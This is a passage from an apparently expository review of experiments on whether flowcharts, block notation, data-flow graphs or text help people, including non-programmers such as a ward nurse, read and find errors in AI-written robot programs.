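A tool that eases some of these problems usually makes others worse. Printing every setting inside its box makes the missing time limit easier to see, but the boxes grow and fewer fit on the screen. Folding steps together fits more on the screen but makes the missing limit harder to see. Green and Blackwell compare the dimensions to the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas, where setting any two determines the third.

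The framework indicates where readers are likely to have trouble, but not how much. Green and Blackwell call it broad-brush, and even "vague", unlike methods that produce a precise measurement. Nobody could use it to calculate whether going from seven boxes to fifty would cut the detection rate from 80% to 70% or to 20%. They also deliberately leave out emotions and the circumstances in which people use a tool, so the dimensions don't account for a reviewer who is at the end of a long shift or who trusts the software because it has always been right before. Of the steps between an error being visible and the program being rejected, the dimensions mostly address whether the reviewer reads the diagram correctly.

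### Approving a program and editing one

Green developed the framework for people who design things, and the tutorial covers four activities: adding information, copying it, modifying it and exploring a design. It doesn't cover approving someone else's work. Two of the best-known dimensions are *viscosity*, the amount of work it takes to make a small change, and *premature commitment*, having to decide something before the necessary information is available. Ritschel and colleagues treat both as matters of creating and editing programs, and most of the other dimensions as matters of understanding existing programs. The table above leaves both out because a nurse who only presses "approve" or "reject" doesn't create or edit the program.

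Viscosity matters again if the nurse has to repair the program. Green and Blackwell quote an account of a shared set of linked documents, in which the people building it could often think of a better structure but kept the poor one because changing it was too much work. A reviewer who has to redraw six arrows to correct a minor fault may be tempted to leave it uncorrected. Yet Green and Blackwell also suggest that high viscosity may suit safety-critical systems, where a small slip can cause a disaster if changes are easy to make. For a robot on a ward, this would favour a screen that makes it easy to reject a program and hard to alter it by accident.

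### Forward and backward questions

The *match-mismatch conjecture* of Gilmore and Green (1984) predicts that people will do better when the notation lays out information in the form they need to answer their question than when they have to reorganise it in their heads.

A *forward question* gives the circumstances and asks what the robot will do, as in "What happens if nobody is there?" A *backward question* gives an action and asks what would lead to it, as in "What could make the robot enter Room 3?" Green and Petre's 1992 paper *When Visual Programs are Harder to Read than Textual Programs* summarises the early evidence, which came from text programs. In 1977, Green found that nested "if... then" programs made the kind of information needed for forward questions relatively easier to find. Gilmore and Green later found that programs stating the conditions for each action made the kind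 needed for backward questions relatively easier to find.

The delivery program's code and flowchart are both in the forward form. A backward version could look like this.

```
GO TO Room 3                  when the pharmacy says "yes"
SAY "Your medicine is here."  when the pharmacy said "yes" and somebody is in Room 3
GO BACK to the pharmacy       when the pharmacy said "yes" and nobody is in Room 3
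STAY at the pharmacy          when no "yes" comes within 2 minutes
```

The first line now shows what could send the robot to Room 3. Predicting what the robot will do in a given situation is harder, because the reader has to check whether each line's conditions are met and then work out the order of the actions.

In the flowchart, the forward question about an empty room takes one decision box and one arrow. To answer the backward question, the reader has to find every box that sends the robot to Room 3, trace every route from the start to each of those boxes, and collect the answers along the way. The result has this form:

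robot enters Room 3 = (all the answers on route 1) or (all the answers on route 2) or ...

The delivery program has one "Go to Room 3" box and one route to it, so the answer is a "yes" at the pharmacy. If a fifty-box program had four such boxes with three routes to each, the full answer would have twelve parts, and a reader who missed one would get it wrong. The arrows help a reader trace a route backwards, but not find the boxes. A nurse who has found one "Go to Room 3" box has to check the other 49 to be sure it is the only one.

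Program size seems to matter. In *Some Evidence for Graphical Readership, Paradigm Preference, and the Match-Mismatch Conjecture*, Chattratichart and Kuljis found that students took longer over backward questions in every diagram layout when the program was long enough to need scrolling, but there was no clear difference for the diagrams of a short program. Other experiments have given conflicting results.

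Some faults are easy to find with forward questions. Asking what happens if somebody is in the room exposes error A, and asking what happens if nobody answers exposes error B. But the reviewer has to think of the circumstance first. To ask a backward question, the reviewer needs only an unwanted outcome, such as the robot leaving the ward with the medicine still on board or driving off while somebody is loading it, and then asks what could cause it. A nurse can probably list such outcomes more easily than the combinations of events that would cause them. Safety engineers often work backward too, as in fault tree analysis, where they start with an accident and reason back to its possible causes.

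Many safety requirements also contain the word "never". To confirm that the robot never enters an isolation room, the reviewer has to rule out every route there, but one forward question tests only one set of circumstances. A flowchart therefore helps more with checking how a delivery normally goes than with checking that something dangerous can't happen.

Software could do the backward tracing. In the 1980s, Green and a colleague tried to build a "programmers' torch" that would answer questions about Basic programs, such as "Under what conditions can line 370 be executed?" A review tool could let the nurse tap Room 3 and read a list of everything that would send the robot there, though the list would still depend on accurate labels.

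Iris Vessey proposed the theory of *cognitive fit* in 1991 to explain when graphs work better than tables, and it leads to a similar prediction. According to the theory, people build a mental picture of a problem from both the display and the task. If the two call for the same kind of picture, people can work with it directly. Otherwise they have to translate, which takes time and introduces mistakes. A flowchart fits questions about the order of the robot's stops, a plain list of rooms fits questions about where the robot may go, and a floor plan fits questions about how close it passes to the bed.

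That is an argument for offering several views of the same program, although each extra view takes time to read. Blackwell and colleagues report an older suggestion that a second representation is redundant if people understand the first well. This hardly applies to a nurse who can't read the code. When they wrote their review, Blackwell and colleagues knew of no experiments on using several representations while writing programs.

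### Reading diagrams as a learned skill

The predictions so far assume that readers can take in whatever the diagram shows. *Why looking isn't always seeing* (Petre, 1995) challenges that assumption. It concludes that how well a notation supports the conventions experts expect matters more than whether it uses text or pictures. Petre and Green had argued in 1993 that people have to learn to read diagrams, much as they learn to read text.

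Much of what diagram readers learn is secondary notation, such as the layout of a circuit diagram. Electronics engineers draw parts that work together close to each other, even if they are far apart on the real circuit board. The official symbols would mean the same in any arrangement, but an engineer who knows the convention can see at a glance what each group is for.

Petre and Green based their argument on watching expert electronics designers and novice users of LabVIEW, a language whose programs resemble circuit diagrams. According to Blackwell and colleagues, the experts chose a way of reading to suit each question and used the spatial groupings in the diagrams. The novices were inconsistent, sometimes changed their approach halfway through a question, and seemed unaware of the groupings. The groups also differed in profession and in the diagrams they used, so the comparison can't show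 that training alone made the difference. Still, the novices had some practice with LabVIEW's notation, more than a nurse would have when approving a first robot program.

It isn't clear which experience would help people read program diagrams. Chattratichart and Kuljis gave students a standard test of finding paths through a diagram, and the scores did not correlate with how well they later read program diagrams. A questionnaire also covered eleven aspects of the students' backgrounds, including previous use of flow diagrams. Only an interest in construction toys such as Lego helped to predict performance. But just 42 students replied, and average interest in such toys differed little across the four performance groups (3.6 to 4.0 out of 5), so this finding is no basis for choosing reviewers.

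### When software arranges the boxes

An engineer who draws a circuit decides which parts to place together. When a tool draws a flowchart of AI-written code, layout software usually places the boxes, typically to keep arrows short and avoid crossings. Ritschel and colleagues count a diagram's arrangement as secondary notation only if somebody chose it deliberately. They add that automatic layout typically discards any arrangement the user made by hand.

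An expert reading such a flowchart loses the layout cues they are used to, and may also see meaning that isn't there. Two boxes may be next to each other only because there was a gap. If the usual case runs straight down from one question but off to the side from the next, a reader who expects it to run straight down will take the wrong branch at the second question. Novices who ignore layout would avoid this mistake, but even they may assume that neighbouring boxes belong together.

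The arrangement can also change between reviews. If the nurse corrects Room 8 to Room 3 and the software moves half the boxes, it is hard to see that nothing else has changed. Keeping the unaffected boxes in place would make the two versions easier to compare.

Fixed layout rules can restore part of what is missing. A tool could always draw the "yes" branch downwards, or put a frame around every loop. Programmers get similar help from indentation, which software can add automatically because it repeats information already in the code. Green and Blackwell distinguish this from notes that add something new, such as why a step is there or whether anyone has tested it. In the paper diaries they describe, people wrote important entries in large letters and took crossings-out as a warning that a day had been hard to plan. Layout software can't add this kind of information because it doesn't have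 it. A language model could write a reason beside each box, but the nurse would then have to check those reasons against the code too.

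## Are diagrams easier to read than text?

Researchers have tested whether diagrams are easier to read than text since the 1970s, usually by giving people programs in different forms and timing their answers to questions about them. The results conflict, partly because the tasks differed and some readers had the code as well as the diagram. Most of the readers were programmers or programming students, and few experiments counted the errors they missed.

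### Flowcharts beside the code

In 1977 Ben Shneiderman and three colleagues reported five experiments in *Experimental investigations of the utility of detailed flowcharts in programming*. Undergraduates who knew Fortran wrote, answered questions about, debugged and modified programs, some with a detailed flowchart and some without. The experiments found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

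The students who had to understand, debug or modify a program always had the code as well. Shneiderman later argued in *Control Flow and Data Structure Documentation* (1982) that this explained the result. The flowcharts had about one box per Fortran statement, which made them longer than the programs, and they left out the comments and data descriptions. People who can read Fortran gain little from seeing the same statements redrawn as boxes.

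Good (1999), in *Programming Paradigms, Information Types and Graphical Representations*, repeats Brooke and Duncan's objection that some students may not have looked at the flowcharts at all. Shneiderman's own 1982 study had a similar problem. He gave 57 students a 223-line Pascal program, and two thirds of them also got a sheet with either a diagram of the program's data or a summary in *pseudocode* (structured English laid out like code). Only a few students used the extra sheet until the experimenters reminded them about it. The data diagram raised their scores, but the pseudocode made no significant difference. In a follow-up experiment, information about the data helped more than information about control flow, whether it came as text or as a picture.

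Good also points out that in the 1977 experiments, students who normally used flowcharts did substantially better when they had one, while students who didn't normally use them did worse. The overall finding obscures this difference.

### Flowcharts instead of the code

Scanlan (1989), in *Structured flowcharts outperform pseudocode*, came to the opposite conclusion. Scanlan had noticed that students on a data-structures course overwhelmingly preferred flowcharts to pseudocode, and tested whether they also understood them better. The students saw the same conditional logic in one form or the other and answered questions about what had to be true for a given action to happen. According to Blackwell and colleagues' summary, the students were faster and more accurate with flowcharts in both simple and complex cases. Good reports that the advantage grew as the algorithms became more complex.

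Shneiderman and his colleagues tested whether a flowchart helps someone who already has readable code, while Scanlan tested which of two descriptions is easier to understand. A nurse who can't read code is closer to Scanlan's students in this respect. Shneiderman accepted the distinction in 1982, writing that extra documentation serves a different purpose when the reader has no program listing.

However, Scanlan tested only three algorithms, and Ranger (1990) objected in *Comments, with reply, on ‘Structured flowcharts outperform pseudocode’* that none of them contained a loop. The delivery program has no loop either, but a robot needs one to patrol a corridor or keep checking whether a door has opened. Ranger also complained that flowcharts require an elaborate editor, but this matters less now that software can draw them.

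Two other experiments with control-flow diagrams support Scanlan's findings. In 1987, Cunniff and Taylor compared Pascal with FPL, a visual language for beginners that uses eleven icons. According to Good, FPL readers answered questions faster and made fewer mistakes, especially when they had to work out which steps would run. In 1986, Vessey and Weber compared decision trees, decision tables and structured English. Decision trees, which are much like flowcharts without loops, were best for backward questions and equal to structured English for forward questions.

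In *Flowcharts versus program design languages* (1983), designers produced better and more detailed designs when they wrote in code-like English than when they drew flowcharts. The flowcharts used more abbreviations and other space-saving devices, which may have made them harder to read. A tool that shortens labels to fit a tablet could make its flowcharts harder to read for the same reason.

### Finding errors in the code

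A flowchart uses symbols in place of words, and its layout branches where the program branches. A series of experiments at General Electric, which Curtis and colleagues published in 1989, tested these two features separately. The researchers described each program in nine formats, using ordinary prose, code-like English or symbols, each arranged as a list, a branching diagram or a hierarchy. The readers were all professional programmers. *Representation of Information in Software Documentation* (Boehm-Davis, 1983) gives the main figures.

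In the first experiment, 72 programmers answered questions from the descriptions alone. Prose was the slowest of the three wordings. The branching layout was the fastest for forward questions and tied with the hierarchy for backward ones. Chattratichart and Kuljis estimated the times for the symbol versions from the published graphs. Forward and backward questions took about 36 and 35 seconds with the branching layout, and about 38 and 43 seconds with the list.

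Another experiment is closer to reviewing. The researchers put three errors into each program, taken from mistakes programmers had made in an earlier experiment. They asked 36 programmers to find and correct the errors by comparing the code with a description. The programmers knew which section contained the errors but not how many there were.

| Description | Mean time to debug |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 18.7 minutes |
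| Code-like English | 14.5 minutes |
| Symbols | 14.2 minutes |

Programmers found errors barely faster with symbols than with code-like English, and the layout made no pronounced difference. They still preferred the branching layout typical of flowcharts, which did help considerably in a separate experiment where programmers had to modify the programs.

The slow times for prose may not apply to a nurse reading plain language. Boehm-Davis suggests that prose was slow partly because readers had to match its descriptions of stored values to the names in the code, which the other versions used directly. A nurse who never looks at the code doesn't have to do this.

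Unlike the nurse, the programmers also had a correct description to compare with the faulty code. A flowchart view of a faulty program shows the same fault, so the nurse can compare it only with their own idea of what the program should do. Because the researchers measured time, the experiment also provides little evidence about how often a reviewer would stop too early and approve an error.

Two debugging studies from the 1980s looked at whether people found the bug. Brooke and Duncan compared flowcharts with program listings. According to Shneiderman, the flowcharts were more useful for tracing which steps had run, but Good reports that they made no difference to whether people correctly identified the bug. Gilmore and Smith added a third format, another kind of structure diagram, and got a similar result.

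### One decision in four notations

The best-known evidence against diagrams comes from a 1991 experiment on LabVIEW, which laboratories use to control their equipment. LabVIEW programs are data-flow graphs that look like circuits. Green, Petre and Bellamy compared LabVIEW's two ways of drawing a decision with two ways of writing one as text. Kiper, Auernheimer and Ames (1997) repeated the experiment and describe it in detail in *Visual Depiction of Decision Statements*.

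Their sample decision is about how to cook something. The first text version nests each test inside the previous one.

```
if leafy:
    if green: grill
    not green:
        if hairy: roast
        not hairy: boil
not leafy:
    if cold: boil
    not cold: fry
```

The second text version gives one rule for each outcome.

```
grill: if leafy and green
fry:   if not leafy and not cold
boil:  if (not leafy and cold)
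       or (leafy and not green and not hairy)
roast: if leafy and not green and hairy
```

One example of a forward question is "It is leafy, hairy and not green. What happens to it?" In the nested version, the reader answers yes to "leafy", no to "green" and yes to "hairy", and arrives at "roast". With the rules, the reader checks and rejects "grill", "fry" and "boil" before reaching "roast".

An example of a backward question is "What has to be true for it to be boiled?" The rule for "boil" lists both sets of conditions. In the nested version, "boil" appears twice, so the reader has to collect the conditions above each one, and a reader who stops at the first gets only half the answer.

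In LabVIEW's *gates* diagram, wires run from the conditions on the left to the outcomes on the right, through symbols for "and", "or" and "not". A simplified version of the part for "boil" looks like this:

```
not leafy ---+
             +-- AND --+
cold --------+         |
                       +-- OR --> boil
leafy -------+         |
not green ---+-- AND --+
not hairy ---+
```

This part is easy enough to follow. The full diagram has more wires running from the same conditions to "grill", "fry" and "roast", and some of them cross.

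The *boxes* diagram has nested frames, each with a switch marked true or false. Readers click the switch to see what the program does in the other case. Part of the time people spent on the boxes diagram went to switching between branches, which an ordinary flowchart doesn't require because it shows both at once. A tool that hides branches until the reader taps would also require this switching.

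Green, Petre and Bellamy tested five people, each with at least six months' experience with LabVIEW and five to fifteen years of programming. Each person answered 16 questions, and every decision had six conditions instead of the four in the cooking example. A backward question could require twelve clicks, because the reader had to set all six conditions for each of two answers.

Blackwell and colleagues report that people took about twice as long to answer questions with the diagrams as with the text, even though everyone had practice with the diagrams. The difference was statistically strong despite the tiny sample (F(1,4) = 52.13, p = 0.002). If the format made no difference, a gap this large would appear in about two such experiments in a thousand. The notations suited forward and backward questions roughly as the match-mismatch conjecture predicts, but that effect was smaller than expected.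 People made few errors with any of the notations, so the diagrams mainly made them slower, not less accurate.

*When Visual Programs are Harder to Read than Textual Programs* added a group of electronics designers, who read circuit diagrams for a living, and a second task. In the second task, people saw two programs side by side and had to say whether they were the same. They were fastest with two texts and slowest with two diagrams, by a surprisingly large margin. Green and Petre attributed the difficulty of such diagrams to "knots" in the graphics that the text does not have.

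A nurse makes a similar comparison when checking a corrected flowchart against the earlier version. The difference may be smaller for a seven-box flowchart, which has no crossing wires. Software can compare two versions exactly, so a tool could mark every changed box and the nurse wouldn't have to search for them.

In 1993 Moher and colleagues repeated the experiment with Petri nets, diagrams in which markers move from circle to circle to show what can happen next. Two of their three versions were slower to read than the matching text, and the third was not significantly different from it. At General Electric, 72 programmers modified programs that ran several processes at once, and they took longest with Petri nets.

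### Technical staff who don't program

Kiper and colleagues suspected that programmers do better with text because they have spent years reading it. They first repeated the LabVIEW experiment with ten experienced programmers who barely knew LabVIEW. One had so much trouble, particularly with the diagrams, that the researchers left his results out. Including them would probably have made the diagrams look even worse.

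| Notation | Mean time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Gates diagram | 193 seconds | 82 |
| Boxes diagram | 107 seconds | 51 |
| Nested text | 67 seconds | 37 |
| One rule per outcome | 57 seconds | 19 |

The mean times average 150 seconds for the diagrams and 62 seconds for the text, so the diagrams took about 2.4 times as long. The large standard deviation for the gates diagram shows that some programmers were much faster with it than others.

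The second experiment included technical non-programmers, whom the researchers defined as engineers, their support staff and technical managers. They worked with technology but did not regularly write software, although some may have taken an introductory programming class. Many were probably more familiar with programming than a nurse is, but they are the closest group to non-expert users in this line of research.

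The researchers calculated how much the diagrams slowed each group down:

slowdown = (time with diagrams − time with text) ÷ time with text

Both groups were faster with text than with diagrams. Diagrams slowed the non-programmers less, and this difference between the groups was barely statistically significant (F(1,15) = 4.94, p = 0.042). The degrees of freedom imply that the comparison covered 17 people, so probably only eight were non-programmers.

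The result fits the idea that programmers' practice with text puts diagrams at a disadvantage, but the researchers measured the slowdown as a percentage, which allows another explanation. Non-programmers may simply read both formats more slowly, which would make their percentage slowdown smaller even if diagrams were just as hard for them. In a made-up example, a programmer takes 60 seconds with text and 120 with a diagram, a slowdown of 100%. A non-programmer who takes 100 seconds with text and 160 with a diagram also needs an extra minute, but that is a slowdown of only 60%. The percentage therefore can't show whether diagrams suit non-programmers better.

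Even at face value, the experiment shows only that diagrams were less of a handicap for non-programmers, not that they helped. Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison since.

### Highlighting and arrows

In Kiper and colleagues' first experiment, programmers complained that the wires in the gates diagram were hard to follow, especially where they crossed. For the second experiment, the researchers made the diagram interactive. Clicking on an outcome changed the colour of the wires leading to it, and clicking on a condition highlighted its wires similarly.

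Nine programmers took 92 seconds on average with the new version of the diagram, compared with 193 seconds for nine other programmers who had used the plain one. The group with the new version was about 13% faster in general, so the researchers raised its time by 13%, to 104 seconds, which was still a reduction of 46% (p = 0.009). Text remained faster than either diagram, since the group that used the plain diagram had needed only 57 to 67 seconds for the two written versions.

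The gain from highlighting may be smaller in a flowchart with few crossing arrows. In a fifty-box flowchart, highlighting every route to "Go to Room 3" would leave readers much less tracing to do when answering a backward question. It would help less with a wrong room number, because the routes to a mistaken "Room 8" would be highlighted in the same way as routes to the correct room. Kiper and colleagues measured how quickly people answered, so whether highlighting helps people notice faults is still untested.

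Simpler details of the drawing matter too. In *An Assessment of Visual Representations for the ‘Flow of Control’* (Chattratichart and Kuljis, 2000), first-year computing students followed routes through a maze to find out which city a traveller would reach. Each route had about 30 steps, shown with arrows, with plain lines or by placing the steps next to each other.

| Way of showing the route | First experiment | Second experiment |
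|---|---|---|
| Arrows | 6.7 seconds | 8.4 seconds |
| Plain lines | 9.6 seconds | 11.6 seconds |
| Steps placed side by side | 10.1 seconds | 13.1 seconds |

In the second experiment, the students also made more mistakes when the steps were only placed side by side. The researchers included times only from students who got at least seven of the nine routes right. Fewer than half of all the students got all nine right. The task required no knowledge of programming, only following a path from one end to the other, so a reviewer who traces a long route through a large flowchart will probably make occasional mistakes.

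### An experiment in which the diagram helped people find errors

In *Advantages of a Visual Representation for Computer Programming*, Whitley, Novick and Fisher (2001) found that LabVIEW diagrams had an advantage over text on the task that matters most to a reviewer. They randomly assigned 31 advanced computer science students to read either LabVIEW diagrams or a text version of the same data-flow language. After a 90-minute lecture, the students spent up to 90 minutes on nine problems.

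In three of the problems, the students traced a program by working out its results from given input values. Both groups were about equally accurate, but the diagram group took longer. In three others, the students had to say in what order pairs of operations could run. In the last three, they compared a program with a written specification to find the one error in the program. The diagram group was more accurate and faster at both of these tasks.

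The slower tracing agrees with the earlier LabVIEW experiments. The better error detection differs from Brooke and Duncan's result, in which flowcharts made no difference to whether people identified the bug. LabVIEW may have had an advantage because a wire shows where a value comes from, while a reader of the text has to match names in different places. If so, a data-flow graph could help a reviewer notice the old sensor reading in error E, but not necessarily swapped branches.

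The choice of text probably mattered too. Green, Petre and Bellamy compared diagrams with ordinary conditional statements, which programmers read every day. Whitley and colleagues used a textual data-flow language, a rare notation that the students were presumably seeing for the first time, so neither group had years of practice with its format. That makes the comparison fairer to diagrams and, in one respect, more relevant to a nurse, for whom both formats are new. But the students knew how to program, had a written specification, and knew that each program contained exactly one error, while a nurse reviewing a robot program has none of these advantages.

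### From LabVIEW to a flowchart on a ward

The results least favorable to diagrams come from data-flow graphs and Petri nets, not flowcharts. Beginners may find control flow easier to start with. In a later experiment by Chattratichart and Kuljis, 21 students learned to read both control-flow and data-flow diagrams. Those who began with data flow answered only 66% of the data-flow questions correctly, while all the other averages were between 77% and 79%. Most of the programming languages that such students already knew were based on control flow, so habit could explain the difference. In *Adding Control-Flow to a Visual Data-Flow Representation*, Dearman, Cox and Fisher (2005) found that adding control flow to data-flow diagrams helped readers, although the complexity of the combined diagram also mattered. A review tool that showed both the robot's steps and the source of every sensor reading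 could easily become cluttered.

The equipment has changed more than the diagrams since these studies. Green, Petre and Bellamy used a black-and-white monitor, and Kiper and colleagues used a colour screen of 1024 by 768 pixels. Modern tablets can highlight routes, zoom and replay a program step by step, which should make tangled wires and long routes easier to follow, but they are smaller than desktop monitors.

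Speed is a poor measure of how well a format works for a reviewer. If a nurse takes two minutes with a flowchart instead of one with text, the extra minute is worthwhile if she catches a wrong room number. The cooking decisions were also arbitrary, so nobody could tell from experience that a hairy leaf should be roasted. But a nurse knows that a robot shouldn't drive away from a waiting patient, so she might notice a fault that careful tracing would miss.

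The strongest hint that people who know a task can use a diagram of it comes from industry. In 1995, Baroth and Hartsough reported on more than 40 projects that used LabVIEW or a similar visual language. According to Blackwell and colleagues, Baroth and Hartsough attributed much of the benefit to better communication between the developers and their customers, who could follow the programs. These customers were scientists and engineers comfortable with circuit diagrams, and the reports were not controlled experiments. In the one direct comparison, two teams built the same system in parallel, and after three months the LabVIEW team had got much further than the team using C. This comparison had only one team per language and tested how quickly they wrote software, not how well people read diagrams.

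For someone who can't read code, the realistic alternative to a flowchart is a numbered list of steps in plain English. None of these experiments tested both formats on people without technical training and counted how many planted errors they found with each.

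## How well do people who cannot program read visual robot programs?

Most readers in the older experiments on text and diagrams could program or were learning to. A 2025 experiment by Ritschel and colleagues is closer to the nurse's situation, because its 113 participants could not program and the programs controlled a robot. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and excluded anyone who reported experience with software development, robotics or visual programming.

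### One condition as blocks and as a graph

The robot drove between workstations, carried items and operated machines. Its programs had two parts. The *tasks* listed what the robot should do, and all participants wrote them with blocks. The *triggers* determined when to do it by combining signals such as a pressed button, a finished machine or an empty gripper. Participants were randomly assigned to work with triggers as blocks (59 people) or as data-flow graphs (54 people).

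A trigger for the delivery robot could look like this in blocks.

```
START A DELIVERY WHEN
  ALL OF
    robot is free
    ANY OF
      nurse has pressed the button
      pharmacy has sent a signal
```

As a data-flow graph, the same trigger could look like this.

```
nurse has pressed the button --+
                               +-- ANY OF --+
pharmacy has sent a signal ----+            |

+-- ALL OF --> start
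robot is free ------------------------------+
```

In both versions, the robot sets off only if it is free. A reader who misses how the parts are nested might think a signal from the pharmacy is enough, and expect the robot to abandon one delivery to start another. Ritschel and colleagues thought graphs might help with such conditions. In the blocks, the reader has to work out "any of" before "all of", so the logic runs from the bottom up even though the robot's tasks run from the top down. The graph's arrows show the order directly.

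The participants first completed three tutorials, which took 29 minutes on average, and two programming tasks. Then 110 of them answered two comprehension questions. For each question, they saw a trigger more complex than the ones they had written and had to pick the correct description from four.

| | Blocks (58 people) | Graph (52 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First trigger | 50 right (86%) | 34 right (65%) |
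| Second trigger | 46 right (79%) | 32 right (62%) |

The paper reports 85% and 78% for blocks, which would fit a group of 59. Both differences between the groups were statistically significant (p = 0.01 and p = 0.04).

With four options, a person who understands nothing still has a one in four chance of being right. If everyone who failed to understand a trigger picked at random, the share who did understand it is:

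share who understood = (share right − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

This gives 82% and 72% for blocks, and 54% and 49% for the graph. The true shares could be lower, because people who only half understand a trigger can often rule out one or two of the descriptions. A nurse reading a flowchart on a tablet has to work out its meaning without a list of descriptions to choose from.

Block users also did better at writing programs. Within the 30-minute limit for each task, 71% of the block group completed the first task and 51% the second, compared with 54% and 37% of the graph group. Only the difference on the first task was significant.

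The second task shows how hard it can be to see a fault in a program. Participants received a working program for one production line and had to add a second line. The obvious solution, copying the program, made the two copies interfere with each other, so the robot put items from one line onto the other. The instructions did not mention this. Participants could run their programs in a simulator as often as they liked and typically did so about six times, but more than half failed to solve the task in time. A reviewer who has to decide whether to run a program would need to spot the interference in the diagram before the first run.

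### Why the graph did worse

Ritschel and colleagues suggest that learning two notations takes more effort than learning one. Some participants also found the graphs themselves confusing. One complained about "random arrows", and another wrote that "it appears like there is a hierarchy even when there is not". The comprehension questions showed each trigger by itself, so the researchers suspect that graphs would be harder to read even in a tool that used only graphs.

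But practice may explain part of the gap. Everyone used blocks for the robot's tasks, so the block group practised its notation throughout the session, while the graph group used graphs only for triggers.

Two questions also cover only a small part of what robot programs can contain. About 50 of the 163 people who agreed to take part withdrew before finishing the tutorials, in similar numbers from both groups. Nobody knows why they left. If some left because the tutorials were too hard, the scores overstate how well the general public would do.

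The result doesn't directly apply to flowcharts either. A flowchart of the delivery trigger would show three checks in order: whether the robot is free, whether the nurse has pressed the button and, if not, whether the pharmacy has sent a signal. The reader would follow one arrow at a time without having to combine "all of" with "any of". That might well be easier, but Ritschel and colleagues did not test it.

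### Preferring the form that people read less well

At the end of the session, the researchers showed each participant the same two triggers in the other form and asked which form seemed easier to learn, read and write. The scale ran from −2, strongly preferring the other form, to +2, strongly preferring their own. Block users averaged between −0.41 and −0.46 and graph users between 0.09 and 0.19, so both groups leaned towards the graph, though graph users did so only slightly.

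The graph appealed more to people who had only looked at it than to people who had used it. Ratings from people who had worked with each form favored blocks instead. On a five-point scale, block users rated the readability of their triggers 3.45, and graph users rated theirs 2.96.

Ritschel and colleagues say novelty and visual appeal could explain this. They had also arranged the graphs by hand to make them easy to read, which is not possible with blocks. Some block users called their own triggers messy and the graphs cleaner. Software that arranges graphs automatically may not have the same effect.

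Another possible reason is that participants saw the unfamiliar form next to the correct description. A diagram can seem clear to somebody who already knows what it means, even if they could not have worked it out themselves. A review tool that puts the language model's summary beside a flowchart could give users the same impression and perhaps make them too confident.

An earlier survey also found that people can prefer one layout without understanding it better. In *Comparing Block-based Programming Models for Two-armed Robots*, Ritschel, Kovalenko and colleagues (2020) showed pictures of robot programs to 273 people, including 110 novices. Some programs were laid out from top to bottom with text labels, and others from left to right with icons. People understood both layouts about equally well but rated the vertical one as more usable.

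The researchers also found two specific misreadings while preparing and running the survey. The programs had one column of blocks for each robot arm. When the researchers showed an early draft to a small group of novices, most read it as a timeline. They assumed that blocks in the same row ran at the same time and that the faster arm waited for the slower one, but the draft had no such rule.

The other misreading came up in what was supposed to be the easiest task. The program moved an object with one arm, and the survey asked how to change where the robot put it down. Only 32% of the novices answered correctly. In such programs, a "location" is a saved position of the arm, and the researchers blame a lack of training in what the term means. A label like "Room 3" is easier to understand, but a hospital robot could also have labels that are similarly unclear to novices, such as "dock B" or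 "approach point".

In the survey's last task, two blocks that open and close the grippers were swapped, so one arm would drop an object before the other could take it. Novices scored well on average, but the score combined questions about timing, which blocks were wrong and how to fix them, and novices could tell from the questions that there was an error. The score therefore doesn't measure how often they would notice the error unprompted.

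### What blocks gain from wording and from shape

Blocks often use plainer words than code, and they put a visible outline around each command. The effects of these two differences are easy to confuse, but research in schools has partly separated them. The students were teenagers learning to program, so they had more training than a nurse would have.

Weintrop and Wilensky (2015), in *Using Commutative Assessments to Compare Conceptual Understanding in Blocks-based and Text-based Programs*, gave 90 students at a US high school the same test three times in ten weeks. Most questions showed a program, usually four or five lines long, and asked what it would do. Each student saw every program as blocks on one occasion and as text on another.

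| Share of answers | Blocks | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Right about a loop, with "repeat" in blocks and "for" in text | 83% | 16% |
| Right about a loop, with "for" in both | 20% | 18% |
| Wrong: both branches of a decision run | 7% | 12% |
| Wrong: a stored value stays the same after the program replaces it | 15% | 31% |
| Wrong: two stored values stay linked after one is copied to the other | 17% | 23% |

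Students understood loops written with "repeat" but not loops written with "for", and an outline around "for" hardly helped, so wording made nearly all the difference. In *The Challenges of Studying Blocks-based Programming Environments* (2015), Weintrop and Wilensky warn that in such comparisons, a gain that comes from the language can be mistaken for an effect of the blocks' shape. Shape and language are hard to separate completely, because the outline helps make friendlier wording possible. A block can hold a whole phrase, such as an instruction to say hello for two seconds, because its edges show where the command starts and ends.

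Students did significantly better with blocks on conditionals, the "if... else" decisions. The outline probably helped, because it shows which steps belong to which branch, while the text version used curly brackets for this. For variables, the names under which a program stores values, the overall difference was not significant, although students made some mistakes less often with blocks.

One of those mistakes is relevant to error E, the old sensor reading. Between 17% and 23% of answers were consistent with the belief that a copied value changes whenever the original does. Someone who believes this would assume that a stored reading called "person in room" updates with the sensor, and would miss the error.

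Another question used a program that printed the same word twice in a row. The students chose an option without the repetition in 39% of answers to the block version and 57% of answers to the text version, as though the computer knew what the programmer had meant. A reviewer who reads this way could miss a swapped branch by assuming that the robot will do the sensible thing.

The students also had to say what some programs were for, such as swapping two values. This is closer to a reviewer's job than predicting the output of a few lines. Weintrop and Wilensky found that scores on these questions differed by less than one percentage point between blocks and text. Understanding each command was not always enough to understand the whole program.

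A later study, *Block-based Comprehension* (Weintrop, Killen and colleagues, 2019), kept the wording constant. It analysed 5,427 US students' answers to a 20-question practice exam. Ten questions showed programs as text, and the other ten showed them as blocks with the same keywords. These blocks were essentially boxes drawn around text, without the colours and jigsaw notches of tools like Scratch.

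The students averaged 8.5 out of 10 on the block questions and 7.7 on the text questions. They did better with blocks on questions about variables, loops, conditionals, functions and the purpose of whole programs. The error rate was 23% with text and 15% with blocks, so simple outlines may have prevented about a third of the mistakes. Familiarity with blocks could explain some of the difference, since the students' course used software that offers both blocks and text.

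A plain-English list of steps can give most of the benefit of good wording without any boxes. To give the benefit of outlines too, the list would have to show which steps belong to which condition, for example by indenting them. A flowchart shows this with arrows, but neither school study tested arrows.

### Writing robot programs with blocks

More studies have asked beginners to write robot programs than to read them. *Evaluating CoBlox* (Weintrop, Afzal and colleagues, 2018) compared a block-based tool called CoBlox with two widely used commercial tools for programming robot arms. The 67 participants worked at an engineering company in non-programming jobs, but they had taken 1.5 programming courses on average, so they were not complete beginners.

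They had an hour for four tasks, in which a simulated arm had to pick up a block and put it down elsewhere. All but one of the 22 CoBlox users attempted the last task, compared with about half of the users of each other tool. CoBlox users also gave their tool higher ratings, and 76% of them mentioned ease of use when asked what they liked.

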